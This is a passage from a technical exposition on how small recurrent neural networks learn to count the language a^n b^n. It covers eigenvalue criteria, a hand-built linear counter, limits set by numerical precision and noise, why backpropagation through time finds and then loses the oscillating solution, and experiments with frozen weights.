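| a | -0.775 | 0.601 | -0.465 | 0.361 | -0.280 | 0.217 | -0.168 | 0.130 |
| b | 1 | -1.36 | 1.85 | -2.52 | 3.42 | -4.65 | 6.33 | -8.61 |

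The threshold has to lie between 4.65 and 8.61 on the negative side, so that the eighth b crosses it but the sixth does not. A string with seven a's narrows this range a little. It enters the b's with a displacement 1/0.775 times as large and of the opposite sign, which is -1.29 on the scale of the second row, and after seven b's it reaches about -8.16. Any threshold between 4.65 and 8.16 on the negative side is therefore right for both strings. If the eigenvalues had the same sizes but were positive, the state would approach the threshold from one side only, and the longer string's seventh b, at 6.33, would also have to stay short of it. The range would then shrink to between 6.33 and 8.16, so oscillation makes the exact position of the threshold less critical.

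These figures leave out the curvature of the maps, which is not small on the first b. The attractor of F_a is 0.39 to the right of the saddle and 0.38 below it. If that displacement lay along the stable direction, the linear estimate would multiply it by -0.349 and put the first unit's activation at -0.086, but a logistic unit's activation cannot go below 0. The exact requirement is that the attractor lies on the saddle's stable manifold, the set of all states that converge to the saddle under repeated application of F_b. This manifold is generally a curve, and the stable eigenvector gives its direction only at the saddle. Rodriguez's second criterion replaces the curve with a straight line, so its accuracy depends on how much the curve bends between the saddle and the attractor.

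A network with fixed weights can have a saddle point like the one in these analyses, whereas a saddle-node bifurcation, like any bifurcation, happens only as the weights change. The lecture notes *Saddle-Node and Period-Doubling Bifurcations* distinguish two types of bifurcation by the eigenvalue when they occur. It is +1 for a saddle-node bifurcation, which typically creates or destroys a pair of fixed points, and -1 for a period-doubling, or flip, bifurcation. Neither eigenvalue of this network's saddle is near +1. If training makes one direction of the saddle repelling by moving its eigenvalue from just above -1 to just below it, the bifurcation is a flip, and it produces the two-step cycle that Rodriguez found.

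### Testing the criteria on more networks

Rodriguez, Wiles and Elman (1999) describe the network as building counters in its state space. The fullest later account of their conditions is in Bodén and Blair's *Learning the Dynamics of Embedded Clauses* (2003). According to Bodén and Blair, the 1999 paper analysed two sets of weights, both oscillating and both able to generalize beyond the training data, and stated the two criteria in essentially the same form as the 1995 report. They say it also added an informal third criterion, that F_b should leave the state at a good starting point for F_a. The calculations above rely on this condition, since every string in them has the same starting displacement. When the rates match and the alignment is good, the condition is largely met automatically, because every string finishes in the same place. The 1999 paper also has a further alignment condition,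 which concerns nested brackets.

Bodén and Blair checked the two main criteria on a larger sample. They used a second-order network, in which the input multiplies the recurrent connections, so F_a and F_b can have different recurrent weights. They trained about 1,200 such networks, each with two state units, on strings up to n = 10. Around 150 succeeded at every depth, and about 80% of those counted by oscillation. In a sample of 60 oscillating networks, the largest eigenvalue averaged -0.68 for F_a and -1.42 for F_b, and their product averaged 0.96 with a standard deviation of 0.07. The average distance from the attractor of F_a to the stable line of F_b was 0.00 to two decimal places.

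Sixty networks are much stronger evidence than four that oscillating solutions share the two properties, and they extend the finding to a different architecture. But all 60 had already succeeded, and a successful network is bound to satisfy the third criterion. Bodén and Blair declined to measure it for that reason, and the objection applies in part to the other two criteria. The sample also does not show how often training produces a network that has matched rates but a misplaced attractor, and fails. The only published eigenvalues for unsuccessful networks are still those of the two monotonic cases from 1995.

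The criteria are also specific to oscillating networks with a saddle. About 15% of the successful second-order networks counted by spiralling. The state circled in towards one fixed point during the a's and circled out in the opposite direction, around a fixed point close to the first, during the b's. These networks have complex eigenvalues, which indicate rotation, and they do not need a stable line to carry the count across the square. Bodén and Blair never found this solution in an SRN with two hidden units, which they attributed to F_a and F_b sharing recurrent weights. The Jacobian supports this explanation, because its off-diagonal entries have the same signs under both symbols, so if both maps rotate the state, they rotate it in the same direction.

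### The comparison with a stack machine

Rodriguez compared the network with a pushdown automaton and found three correspondences. The coordinated trajectories function as the stack or counter, a region of activation values corresponds to a control state, and a change in activation corresponds to a transition.

The comparison is limited, as noted earlier, because the automaton keeps memory and control separate. In a configuration such as (p,3), either the control state or the counter value can change without the other. During most of a string, an observer can read something similar from the network. The part of the square containing the state shows whether the network is reading a's or b's, and the displacement from the nearby fixed point gives the number. Near the end of the b's, however, this distinction disappears, because the displacement that means "none left" also changes the prediction.

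The oscillating network can also represent the same count with two different states. A counter holds 3 after both aaa and aaaaabb, but, as Bodén and Blair point out, the network's states after these strings are in different parts of the square, the first produced by F_a and the second by F_b. Their spiralling networks are closer to the automaton in this respect, because their two fixed points nearly coincide and equal counts give nearly equal states.

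Rodriguez found the network interesting as a model of language partly because of this inseparability. A pushdown automaton with a small stack can explain why people struggle with deeply nested clauses. It less easily explains evidence that the meaning of the words makes such clauses easier, because the size of the stack would then have to depend on meaning. In 1992 Weckerly and Elman had trained a network that processed nested sentences better when the verbs gave semantic clues. Rodriguez suggested that if memory is a trajectory through the same activations that respond to the words, one can ask how the content of a sentence alters the trajectory, for instance by moving a fixed point or changing a rate of contraction. The a^n b^n networks could not test this idea because their two symbols have no meaning.

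## An exact linear counter and the errors that limit it

A network that met Rodriguez's two criteria exactly would predict a^n b^n correctly at every depth if its activations had unlimited precision. Hölldobler and colleagues designed finely tuned networks of this kind in 1997. According to Wiles and colleagues, Hölldobler's group derived the weights analytically and kept the oscillation of the trained networks, but replaced the logistic update with a linear one. Bodén and colleagues add that monotonic solutions can also be designed, although they never saw backpropagation through time (BPTT) find one that generalized.

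Rodriguez mentions in *Representing the Structure of a Simple Context-Free Language* that Hava Siegelmann had already proved in her 1993 dissertation that recurrent networks can contain such counters, each made of one linear unit connected only to itself.

### A counter with exact weights

The one-dimensional counter of Rodriguez and Wiles halves a distance on each a and doubles it on each b. A single linear unit in an SRN can't do this, because it has the same recurrent weight under both symbols and the input only adds a constant. The network needs one unit that halves and another that doubles, and each has to stay out of the way while the other works. For a hand-built palindrome counter, Rodriguez and Wiles used a clipped linear function f, which leaves values between 0 and 1 unchanged, turns anything below 0 into 0 and turns anything above 1 into 1. Their input weights switched the counting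 on or off. The same approach gives a two-unit counter for a^n b^n:

```
h1(t) = f( -0.5·h1(t-1)              + 0.75·A(t) )
h2(t) = f( -2·h1(t-1)  - 2·h2(t-1)   + 1.5·B(t)  )
```

Starting from (0, 0), it processes aaabbb like this:

| Input | start | a | a | a | b | b | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.5625 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| h2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0 |

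During the a's, the second unit's net input is never positive, so h2 stays at 0. The first unit has a fixed point at 0.5, and each a halves h1's distance from that point and moves h1 to the other side of it. The first b sets h1 to 0 and h2 to 1.5 - 2·h1, using the previous value of h1. This doubles the displacement and transfers it to the second unit, whose fixed point is also 0.5. Each later b doubles the displacement again. After n halvings and n doublings, the displacement is back to its original size, so h2 ends at 0 for every n and the network is ready for the next string.

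The second-to-last b leaves h2 at 0.75, and the third-to-last leaves it at 0.375. Every earlier value is also at least 0.375, so any threshold between 0 and 0.375 works at every depth. The fixed points are at (0.5, 0) for F_a and (0, 0.5) for F_b, not far from those of the trained network in Wiles and colleagues' chapter.

Let λ be the eigenvalue that governs the counting under F_a, and μ the one under F_b. Any pair with λμ = 1, not just -0.5 and -2, brings strings of every depth to the same finishing point, as in the earlier calculation.

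### What a one per cent error does

Suppose the second unit's weight on itself is -1.98 instead of -2. The table gives the depth the counter reaches with exact arithmetic and a threshold at h2 = 0.2, for several values of the input weight from b.

| Self-weight of second unit | Input weight from b | Depth reached |
|---|---|---|
| -2 | 1.5 | unlimited |
| -1.98 | 1.5 | 7 |
| -1.98 | 1.505 | 13 |
| -1.98 | 149/99 = 1.50505... | 50 |

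The counter stops at depth 7 because the change in the self-weight moves the fixed point of F_b from 0.5 to about 0.5034, while the first b still maps the attractor's position to 0.5. This is the misalignment that Rodriguez's second criterion concerns. The initial error of 0.0034 nearly doubles with each b, and on the eighth b of a^8 b^8 it leaves h2 at 0.44, on the wrong side of the threshold. The change also lowers λμ to 0.99, but this does not cause the failure.

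Raising the input weight to 149/99 makes the attractor's image land on the new fixed point again, so the only remaining error is the mismatch in rates. Rounding that weight to 1.505 reduces the depth by 37 levels. A change in the third decimal place can multiply the depth several times over, which makes it less surprising that Wiles and Elman extended their network to depth 85 with small changes to its weights.

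### How far mismatched rates can go

When the alignment is perfect and only the rates are slightly off, there is a simple formula for the depth. It is a calculation from the linear model, not one of Rodriguez's findings. Let D be the displacement with which strings would finish if λμ were exactly 1. It includes any constant factor that the jump from a to b contributes, which is the same for every string. Near the end of a string of depth n, the displacements are

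```
after the last b:              D·(λμ)^n
after the b before the last:   D·(λμ)^n / μ
two b's before the last:       D·(λμ)^n / μ²
```

In an oscillating network, where λ and μ are both negative, the last b always leaves the state on the threshold's side of the fixed point and the b before it leaves the state on the other. The nearest competitor is therefore two b's before the last, with a displacement smaller by a factor of μ². A threshold at distance T from the fixed point works up to depth N if

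```
|D|·(λμ)^n  >  T  >  |D|·(λμ)^n / μ²      for every n from 1 to N
```

If λμ is above 1, the finishing displacement grows with n. The left-hand inequality is then tightest for n = 1 and the right-hand one for n = N, and a suitable T exists only if (λμ)^(N-1) is less than μ². Taking logarithms gives

```
N - 1  <  2·ln|μ| / |ln(λμ)|
```

If λμ is below 1, the finishing displacement shrinks instead, and the same formula holds but the limit is two levels higher. Strings of depth 1 and 2 have no b two steps before the last, so they do not constrain the threshold from that side.

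For a monotonic pair, with λ and μ both positive, the state stays on one side. The competitor is then the second-to-last b, whose distance is smaller by a factor of only μ. As a result, ln μ replaces 2·ln|μ|, and a given mismatch allows only about half the depth that it does with oscillation.

The formula assumes the best possible threshold. For the last version of the counter above, it gives 136, or 138 with the two extra levels. The counter reaches 138 with a threshold of about 0.379, where very little space remains, but only 50 with a threshold of 0.2.

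The next table applies the formula, without the two extra levels, to the trained networks with published eigenvalues that oscillate around a saddle.

| Network | λ | μ | λμ | Depth limit from the rates | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rodriguez's | -0.7095 | -1.455 | 1.032 | 24 | 16 |
| Trained by Wiles | -0.637 | -1.536 | 0.978 | 40 | 25 |
| Wiles and colleagues' chapter | -0.775 | -1.36 | 1.054 | 12 | at least 8 |

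The two networks with known depths stopped at about two-thirds of their limits. Rounding in the published eigenvalues could shift the limit for Wiles's network by about two levels in either direction, but it barely affects the limit for Rodriguez's. As the formula predicts, the better-matched network reached the greater depth, although two networks are too few to confirm the formula.

### What the linear model leaves out

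Some of the shortfall probably comes from a small misalignment in the jump between the two fixed points. If the threshold is midway through its allowed range, a misalignment of about 0.0005 of the distance D would be enough to make Rodriguez's network fail at depth 17, and about 0.000002 of D would be enough to make Wiles's network fail at depth 26. Rodriguez read the position of the stable line from a diagram to about two decimal places, which is too coarse to show errors this small.

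The curve of the logistic function matters most on short strings, because the network starts their b's far from the saddle. The last few b's of every string also pass through a region where the map bends towards its two-step cycle. Each map's second eigenvalue also adds a displacement, which has little time to die away when n is 1 or 2. These effects can help as well as hurt, because a bend in the map can bring the finishing points of short strings closer to those of long ones.

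The formula therefore gives an estimate, not a strict ceiling. All 60 oscillating networks in Bodén and Blair's sample had succeeded at depth 10. Yet by the formula, a network with the average μ and a λμ of 0.89, one standard deviation below the average, would have a limit of 7, or 9 with the two extra levels. Networks with a low λμ may have had a larger μ to compensate, or the curvature may have helped them.

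The formula fails for one of Rodriguez's monotonic networks. With λ = 0.242 and μ = 1.29, it predicts a limit of one or two levels, but the network reached depth 7. The network therefore cannot have counted by contracting towards one fixed point and expanding away from the other as the linear model describes. Its success on short strings must have come from parts of the two maps that the largest eigenvalues do not capture.

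### Where numerical precision runs out

Even with perfect weights, a real computer's finite precision limits how deep the exact counter can count. The counter represents a count of n as 0.5 plus or minus 2^-(n+1), which the computer must store in 24 significant binary digits in single precision or 53 in double precision. With the usual rounding, the counter works up to depth 24 in single precision and depth 52 in double precision. After one more a, h1 rounds to exactly 0.5, the first b then puts h2 at exactly 0.5, and the network predicts b forever.

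The limit depends on the position of the fixed point as well as on the number of digits. Floating-point numbers are much more closely spaced near zero, so a unit that halved its distance from 0 instead of 0.5 at each step could continue for more than a thousand steps in double precision. The trained networks do not have this advantage because they oscillate around activations away from zero, 0.44 in Wiles and colleagues' network and about 0.85 in Rodriguez's.

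Wiles's trained network shrinks the displacement more slowly than the exact counter does. But on a string of depth 25, the 24 b's after the first still multiply the displacement, and any error in it, by about 30,000. An error of 0.00001 in the state after the first b therefore grows to about 0.3 by the end of the string.

To see where precision runs out, suppose the displacement starts at 0.3 and the fixed point is between 0.5 and 1, where neighbouring floating-point numbers are about 6·10^-8 apart in single precision and 1.1·10^-16 apart in double. The table gives the largest number of a's after which the displacement is still larger than this spacing.

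| λ | Single precision | Double precision |
|---|---|---|
| -0.637 | 34 | 78 |
| -0.7095 | 44 | 103 |
| -0.775 | 60 | 139 |

These figures are somewhat optimistic, because each step adds its own rounding error. At λ = -0.637, this lowers them by about four or five levels in the worst case. Rounding is still unlikely to have stopped the trained networks at depths 16 and 25. In single precision, Wiles's network was within a few levels of its limit, but Rodriguez's was well below its limit.

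At λ = -0.637, however, the displacement after 85 a's would be about 7·10^-18, too small even for double precision. If its fixed point was in this range, the network that Wiles and Elman adjusted by hand must have contracted more slowly. By the same spacing test, its |λ| must have been at least about 0.66 in double precision or 0.83 in single.

A slower contraction also makes the alignment easier, but the rates then have to match more closely. The next table shows the error tolerances required for depth 85 at different values of λ. Each tolerance assumes that the other kind of error is zero, and the displacement again starts at 0.3.

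| λ | λμ must be within | Misalignment allowed, as a share of D | Displacement after 85 a's |
|---|---|---|---|
| -0.7 | 0.85% of 1 | 3·10^-14 | 2·10^-14 |
| -0.8 | 0.53% of 1 | 2·10^-9 | 2·10^-9 |
| -0.9 | 0.25% of 1 | 0.000015 | 0.00004 |
| -0.95 | 0.12% of 1 | 0.0007 | 0.004 |

At λ = -0.7, someone adjusting the weights by hand would have to get the alignment right to about fourteen digits. At -0.95, three or four digits are enough, and the rates must match to about one part in a thousand. Small manual adjustments are therefore far more likely to have produced a network near the bottom of the table, where both eigenvalues are close to -1 and the network is close to the bifurcation border on both symbols.

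Wiles and colleagues suggest that precision is a better measure of these networks' resources than memory, the measure used for conventional automata. At λ = -0.637, each a requires about 0.65 binary digits of precision, so counting to 85 takes about 55 digits, whereas an ordinary binary register needs only seven.

### Random noise

Rounding always changes a given number in the same way, but the activations of a physical device would also vary at random. Wiles and colleagues expect this noise to make errors gradually more likely as strings get longer. They contrast this with a computer that runs out of memory, which works perfectly up to some input size and then fails outright.

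In a counting network, the gradual decline in accuracy spans only a few levels of depth. One example is a linear counter with λ = -0.637, perfectly matched rates, a starting displacement of 0.3, and normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of one millionth added at every step. With a well-placed threshold, it gets fewer than one string in a thousand wrong at depth 22, but about 3% at depth 23, 17% at 24, 38% at 25 and 58% at 26. Making the noise ten times smaller shifts this range only about five levels deeper.

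The limit remains unless the noise is eliminated entirely. Maass and Orponen (1998), in *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations*, proved that arbitrarily small analog noise reduces a system to the power of a finite automaton if its state stays within a bounded region of a finite-dimensional space. This includes recurrent networks with arbitrary real-valued weights. The theorem assumes that noise moves the state at random after every step, according to a probability density that depends on where the noise-free step would have put it. The density has to be uniformly continuous on each of finitely many pieces of the state space, a condition that Maass and Orponen call mild. The noise in different units may be correlated.

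For some fixed ρ > 0, the system must also accept every string in the language with probability at least 1/2 + ρ and every other string with probability at most 1/2 - ρ. By the theorem, any language a noisy system can recognize in this sense is regular, meaning that some finite-state machine recognizes it. Casey had earlier considered the special case of bounded noise and perfectly reliable output.

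For a^n b^n, the reasoning resembles the proof that no finite-state machine recognizes the language. After i a's, the noisy network has a probability distribution over states instead of a single state. Suppose the distributions after i a's and after j a's are nearly the same, for different i and j. Reading i b's next then gives nearly the same probability of acceptance, but that probability has to be above 1/2 by the margin for a^i b^i and below 1/2 by the margin for a^j b^i. The distributions for different numbers of a's must therefore all differ by some minimum amount. Noise smooths the distributions so much that only finitely many can be that far apart, so at least two counts must have distributions too close together for the network to accept one string and reject the other by the margin.

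The theorem concerns recognition, but the SRNs learned to predict. Rodriguez and Wiles note that a network that makes every possible prediction correctly can also recognize strings, by rejecting any string whose next symbol does not match the prediction. If a noisy SRN predicted a^n b^n with a fixed reliability at every depth, and the recognizer built from it were equally reliable, this would contradict the theorem.

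The languages a network can recognize depend on the type of noise. Maass and Sontag showed that with Gaussian noise, which can in principle move any state anywhere, a network cannot even recognize every regular language. Their example is the set of binary strings that begin with 0. The network has to remember the first symbol until the string ends, but the noise gradually erases the difference between the two possible memories.

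Maass and Orponen proved that for every regular language over two symbols, some recurrent network can recognize the language without error under a nonzero level of bounded noise, which can move each activation only a limited distance. The strings of a^n b^n up to any fixed depth, such as 85, form a finite set and hence a regular language. Some network can therefore recognize them perfectly despite a small amount of bounded noise, though it need not count the way the trained SRNs did.

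## Why backpropagation finds the solution and loses it

Rounding and noise limit every counting network, but most networks trained in the 1990s failed long before reaching that limit. Backpropagation through time (BPTT) rarely found suitable weights, and when it did, further training usually spoiled them. Tonkes and Wiles analysed this instability in *Learning a context-free task with a recurrent neural network* (1999), written for a 1997 conference.

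According to a summary by Tonkes and colleagues, Tonkes and Wiles trained 100 networks with nine copies of the hidden units, and 13 of them at some point predicted every string from n = 1 to n = 12. The fastest took about 5,000 training strings to do so. Each network was tested after every one of the 10,000 strings, and none passed more than 20 of these tests.

### How often training succeeds

Bodén and colleagues ran a larger set of experiments to look for the cause. They trained two-unit networks on strings up to n = 10, with n = 2 the most common depth, and updated the weights after each string. They counted a network as successful if it predicted every depth up to 12 at some point during 20,000 strings, even if it lost the solution later.

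They varied the number of steps over which BPTT unfolded the network, the learning rate (fixed at 0.3 or adaptive) and the target outputs (1 and 0, or the softer 0.9 and 0.1). They trained 47 networks with each combination. The table gives the percentage that succeeded.

| Targets, learning rate | 5 steps | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/0, fixed | 9 | 13 | 38 | 15 | 23 | 21 | 34 | 12 |
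| 0.9/0.1, fixed | 0 | 4 | 0 | 9 | 19 | 53 | 36 | 6 |
| 1/0, adaptive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 23 | 11 | 23 | 0 |
| 0.9/0.1, adaptive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 13 | 6 | 0 |
| Mean | 2.3 | 4.3 | 9.5 | 8.0 | 16.3 | 24.5 | 24.8 | 4.5 |

Bodén and colleagues put the average success rate at around 20%. That matches the first row of the table, but the mean over all 32 populations is about 12%. Their best figure, 60%, came from a variant that limited the length of the training strings to the number of unfolded steps. They did not consider this variant significantly better than the others. In a population of 47, 60% is only three more successes than the 53% in the table.

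Training succeeded most often when BPTT unfolded about as many steps as there were a's in the deepest training string. This is likely because, with fewer steps, the error at the end of the deepest strings never reaches the a's. Wiles and Elman's eight-step training had the same limit.

This does not explain the drop at twelve steps, which appears in all four rows and is too large to be due to chance. Bodén and colleagues give no reason for it. They report that networks with up to twelve copies stayed near the solution for longer, so the settings that help a network keep a solution may not be the ones that help it find one.

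### One solution in eight versions

Bodén and colleagues saved the weights of about 200 successful networks. All the networks counted by oscillation, and a cluster analysis sorted their weights into eight groups, which were mirror images of a single solution.

The eight versions come from two symmetries of the network. Its behaviour stays the same if the two hidden units swap places. It also stays the same if one unit is flipped, so that its activation h becomes 1 - h, provided the weights into and out of that unit change sign, its self-weight stays the same, and the biases are adjusted to compensate. Each unit can be flipped or not, and the two units can be in either order, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions. In the state space, these correspond to the eight rotations and reflections of a square.

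Bodén and colleagues converted every network to one standard form, in which the first unit oscillates during the a's and the second during the b's. BPTT had therefore found the same mechanism each time, despite different starting weights and training settings.

### The bifurcation border

To see where these weights lie, Bodén and colleagues treated each hidden unit as the single self-connected unit described earlier, with self-weight w and a bias b that includes the input's contribution. For a fixed point at x, the bifurcation border, where the slope is -1, is

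```
w = -1 / (x·(1-x))
b = ln( x/(1-x) ) + 1/(1-x)
```

As x runs from 0 to 1, these equations trace a curve with its tip at w = -4, b = 2. A unit with a self-weight between -4 and 0 has an attracting fixed point whatever its bias. At w = -6, the fixed point repels if b is between about -0.05 and 6.05 and attracts otherwise.

Bodén and colleagues started the unit at 0.5 and counted the steps it took to settle, to within 0.001, into a fixed point or a two-step cycle. Plotted over all values of w and b, the counts form a ridge along the border. The linear approximation explains the ridge. For units with a fixed point at 0.5, the next table gives how many steps a displacement takes to shrink from 0.3 to 0.001 on the attracting side, or to grow from 0.001 to 0.3 on the repelling side.

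| Attracting slope (self-weight) | Repelling slope (self-weight) | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| -0.5 (-2) | -2 (-8) | 8 |
| -0.7 (-2.8) | -1.43 (-5.7) | 16 |
| -0.8 (-3.2) | -1.25 (-5) | 26 |
| -0.9 (-3.6) | -1.11 (-4.4) | 54 |

The two slopes in each row multiply to 1, as they must for the rates to match. The network can fit in many oscillations only when both units are close to the border between attracting and repelling, with the a unit just on the attracting side and the b unit just on the repelling side. The successful networks generally had this arrangement. Bodén and colleagues attribute the outliers to the two units not working independently.

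How close the units have to be to the border depends on the cut-off of 0.001. In the network trained by Wiles, which has an eigenvalue of -0.637 for F_a, the displacement falls below that cut-off after about 13 a's. The network still reached depth 25 because the computer stored much smaller displacements. Being near the border is therefore not strictly necessary for deep counting, but it makes the alignment less delicate.

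### Three phases of training

Training usually starts from small weights, which put both units well inside the attracting region. Wiles and colleagues point out that one unit then has to cross that region's border to become the repelling unit for the b's.

Bodén and colleagues followed the weights during training and found three phases. At first, the weights move smoothly towards the region where many oscillations fit. Near its border, the updates become irregular and the weights fluctuate. Eventually a large change moves the network out of the region. Wiles and colleagues add that networks can regain the solution and lose it again.

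In all the cases Bodén and colleagues studied, the damage came from large simultaneous changes in a unit's bias and its input weight, while the self-weight stayed fairly stable. Judging by the equations, the bias and input weight probably change together because the input equals 1 when the unit's own symbol is on, so both receive the same correction. The unit hardly responds during the other symbol, so its bias receives little correction then. A single update therefore moves the effective bias about twice as far as it moves either the bias or the input weight alone, and changes in the effective bias move a unit across the border.

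The weights keep changing even after a network has found the solution. The first b of each string is unpredictable, so even a perfect network makes an error there, and training with a fixed learning rate adjusts the weights in response after every string.

### Where the irregular gradients come from

The order of the strings does not seem to explain the fluctuations. Strings of different depths require different weight changes, so a short string followed by a long one might move the weights back and forth. But Bodén and colleagues found no correlation between the weight changes and the difference in length between consecutive strings.

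They then took a successful network, varied the self-weight and effective bias of one hidden unit at a time, and computed the gradient over all the training depths together. Near the border, the gradient changed abruptly in both size and direction, and they described the error surface as littered with "deep narrow potholes". Longer strings made the surface more complex. BPTT changes each weight in proportion to the gradient, so the weights change by a large amount where the surface is steep.

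Bodén and colleagues blame the bifurcation, because a unit's behaviour changes radically when its weights cross the border. Its long-run behaviour does, but training strings are short. Over ten steps, a slope of -0.98 shrinks a displacement from the fixed point to 0.82 times its original size, and a slope of -1.02 grows it to 1.22 times. The path over those ten steps therefore changes only gradually as the fixed point turns from attracting to repelling.

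Later work on recurrent networks also separates bifurcations from steep gradients. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012) disputes Doya's 1993 hypothesis that crossing a bifurcation makes gradients explode, arguing that a crossing is neither necessary nor sufficient. A bifurcation may have no effect in the part of the state space that the network is using. According to the paper, it is sufficient for the state to cross between basins of attraction, the sets of starting states that lead to different attractors. *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* (2023) gives Doya's hypothesis some support by proving that certain bifurcations send the gradient towards infinity or zero. But the proof covers a class of networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative input and pass positive input unchanged, rather than the logistic units used here.

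In the counting solution, a long run of b's brings the state toward a two-step cycle. The side of the saddle's stable line where the state starts determines which of the cycle's two points it approaches on even steps, so the line is a basin boundary for F_b applied twice. Each additional a brings the state after the first b closer to this line, so on the longest strings a small change in the weights can move the state across it.

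The earlier formula for a misaligned network shows how this affects the gradient. An error e in the state after the first b contributes λb^(n-1)·e to the final displacement. With an eigenvalue of -1.42, the average in Bodén and Blair's sample, the error grows 16.5-fold at depth 9 and 23.5-fold at depth 10, with opposite signs. A change that moves the final state outwards at one depth moves it inwards at the next, and the effect is largest on the longest strings. The total gradient is the sum of these large, conflicting terms, so it can easily change direction. This explains the greater irregularity with longer strings without requiring a sudden change at the border.

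### Weights that have to change together

The connection from the first hidden unit to the second carries the count from the a's to the b's. Bodén and colleagues found that a slight change in this connection's weight greatly affected the start of the second oscillation. The learning signal acted mainly on the size of the oscillation's steps, with opposite effects on odd and even depths, as described earlier.

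Across the successful networks, this weight had a strong positive correlation with the weight from the a input to the first unit and a strong negative correlation with the weight from the second unit back to the first.

The exact linear counter shows why the first two weights might rise together. Its attractor for F_a is at h1 = 0.5, and its weight from the first unit to the second is -2. Raising the input weight from a by 4%, from 0.75 to 0.78, moves the attractor to 0.52. If nothing else changes, the first b no longer maps the attractor to the fixed point of F_b, and with a threshold at h2 = 0.2 the counter's depth falls from unlimited to 3. Raising the connecting weight from -2 to -1/0.52, or about -1.92, makes the counter work at every depth again, so many pairs of values are correct, but the correct value of each weight depends on the other.

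BPTT computes each weight's correction as if the other weights stayed fixed, so small changes to individual weights can together break the relationship between them. When Bodén and colleagues adjusted the three correlated weights together by hand, in line with the correlations, learning became much more stable. They tried this in only one test network, but the result supports their view that the search should change the critical weights jointly, and that a better learning algorithm in the same weight space would not be enough.

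### Training to depth 10 and counting to depth 20

Even a network that learns every training string may not be able to handle much longer ones. The linear model's depth formula shows how closely the rates must match for each depth. Here λ and μ are again the eigenvalues for the a's and the b's. The table uses μ = -1.42 and the best possible threshold, and its last column assumes perfectly matched rates.

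| Depth | λμ must lie between | Misalignment allowed, relative to depth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 and 1.08 | 1 |
| 12 | 0.93 and 1.07 | 1/2 |
| 20 | 0.96 and 1.04 | 1/33 |
| 30 | 0.97 and 1.02 | 1/1,100 |

A network with λμ = 1.06 can predict every training string and pass the test at depths 11 and 12, but by this estimate it cannot get beyond depth 13. To reach depth 20, it would need more closely matched rates and a much more precise alignment, neither of which is necessary to predict the training strings.

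BPTT continues to adjust a network that gets every string right, because it minimizes the squared difference between the outputs and their targets. Tonkes and colleagues note that researchers judge the network by a different measure, the depth it reaches with a cut-off of 0.5. Better-matched rates make the finishing states more alike, which could reduce the squared error slightly and so provide some indirect pressure towards deeper counting. But this pressure comes only from depths up to 10, and the most frequent strings are short and need little precision.

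Whether a network generalizes to much greater depths therefore depends largely on where in the permitted range training happens to leave the weights. This fits the wide spread of depths that Wiles and Elman's 20 networks reached after training on the same set.

### Whether Elman's original training could find the solution

Bodén and colleagues inferred from the effect of unfolding that a simple recurrent network trained with Elman's (1990) truncated method should not be able to learn the oscillating solution without additional constraints. With this method, an error on the last b can change how the network uses its previous state, but the error is not propagated back to the a's that produced the count.

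Bodén and colleagues' table supports their conclusion about one step of unfolding only indirectly, by extrapolation, because they tested nothing below five steps. Success was rare with five steps, but four of the 47 networks in one population still managed it.

In *Artificial Evolution of Syntactic Aptitude*, Batali used ordinary backpropagation to train 513 networks from random starting weights, each on about 33,000 strings with n from 2 to 13. The networks had ten hidden units, seven of which fed back into the input layer. In nearly all of them, the prediction of b started high after the first b and then gradually gave way to a prediction that the string would end. They had learned roughly how long strings tend to be, but they did not count the a's.

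Batali then used simulated evolution to choose the starting weights, keeping the 8 of 24 networks that learned best in each generation and altering copies of their starting weights. After 155 generations, ordinary backpropagation from the evolved weights could produce a network with a counting unit whose activation rose with each a and fell with each b. Even with this additional constraint on the starting weights, the result was a monotonic counter rather than an oscillating one.

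Zuidema (1999), in *Rule-learning in recurrent neural networks*, repeated the experiment from random starting weights as a student project. The network's error settled at about 15%, close to the 14% it would get by repeating its input. When the network was trained only on the string aaaabbbb, however, it learned to predict the string perfectly within 5,000 presentations, and some of its units acted as counters. That task is much easier, because there are always four b's and the network does not have to work out their number from the a's. In *Recurrent network learning AnBn*, Zuidema later took this result as a sign that simple recurrent networks can represent a real solution to the full task.

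Neither experiment isolates the effect of unfolding. Both used a third symbol to mark the ends of strings, and Batali's networks were much larger than those of Bodén and colleagues. A direct test would train otherwise identical two-unit networks with one step of unfolding and with ten.

In 1991, Elman showed that his method could learn some nested structure when the training sentences became more complex in four stages. Zuidema tried a similar schedule on a^n b^n, adding one string at a time. The network occasionally did well with two strings, but after the third was added, it never again did better than a trivial solution.

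## Frozen weights and hill-climbing: networks that counted further

Backpropagation through time (BPTT) adjusts all sixteen weights at once, following a gradient that becomes irregular near the solution. In 1998 Tonkes and colleagues tried to avoid this problem, first by having BPTT adjust fewer weights and then by replacing it with a random search that scored networks by the depth they reached.

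### Copying part of a solution

They trained one network on strings up to n = 10 and saved its weights when it also predicted n = 11 and n = 12. They then copied some of these weights into new networks and froze them. They set the other weights to random values between -1 and 1 and trained them with BPTT on 10,000 strings, using the same settings Tonkes and Wiles had used earlier. After each string, they tested the network on every n from 1 to 12.

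The table shows the seven sets of frozen weights for which they published results, with the earlier unfrozen networks in the first row. "Cross-connections" are the two weights between the hidden units, and "self-connections" are each unit's weight on itself.

| Frozen weights | Networks | Successful | Most tests passed by one network | Fewest strings needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 13% | 20 | about 5,000 |
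| All weights and biases of the hidden units | 50 | 44% | 44 | 70 |
| Output | 50 | 52% | 85 | 2,092 |
| Output and self-connections | 25 | 96% | 23 | 540 |
| Output and cross-connections | 25 | 0% | – | – |
| Output and all recurrent | 50 | 0% | – | – |
| All recurrent | 50 | 0% | – | – |
| All except recurrent | 25 | 48% | 94 | 5,440 |

Tonkes and colleagues found no simple relationship between the frozen weights and the success rate. They suggested that some choices of frozen weights kept BPTT out of regions it had to search.

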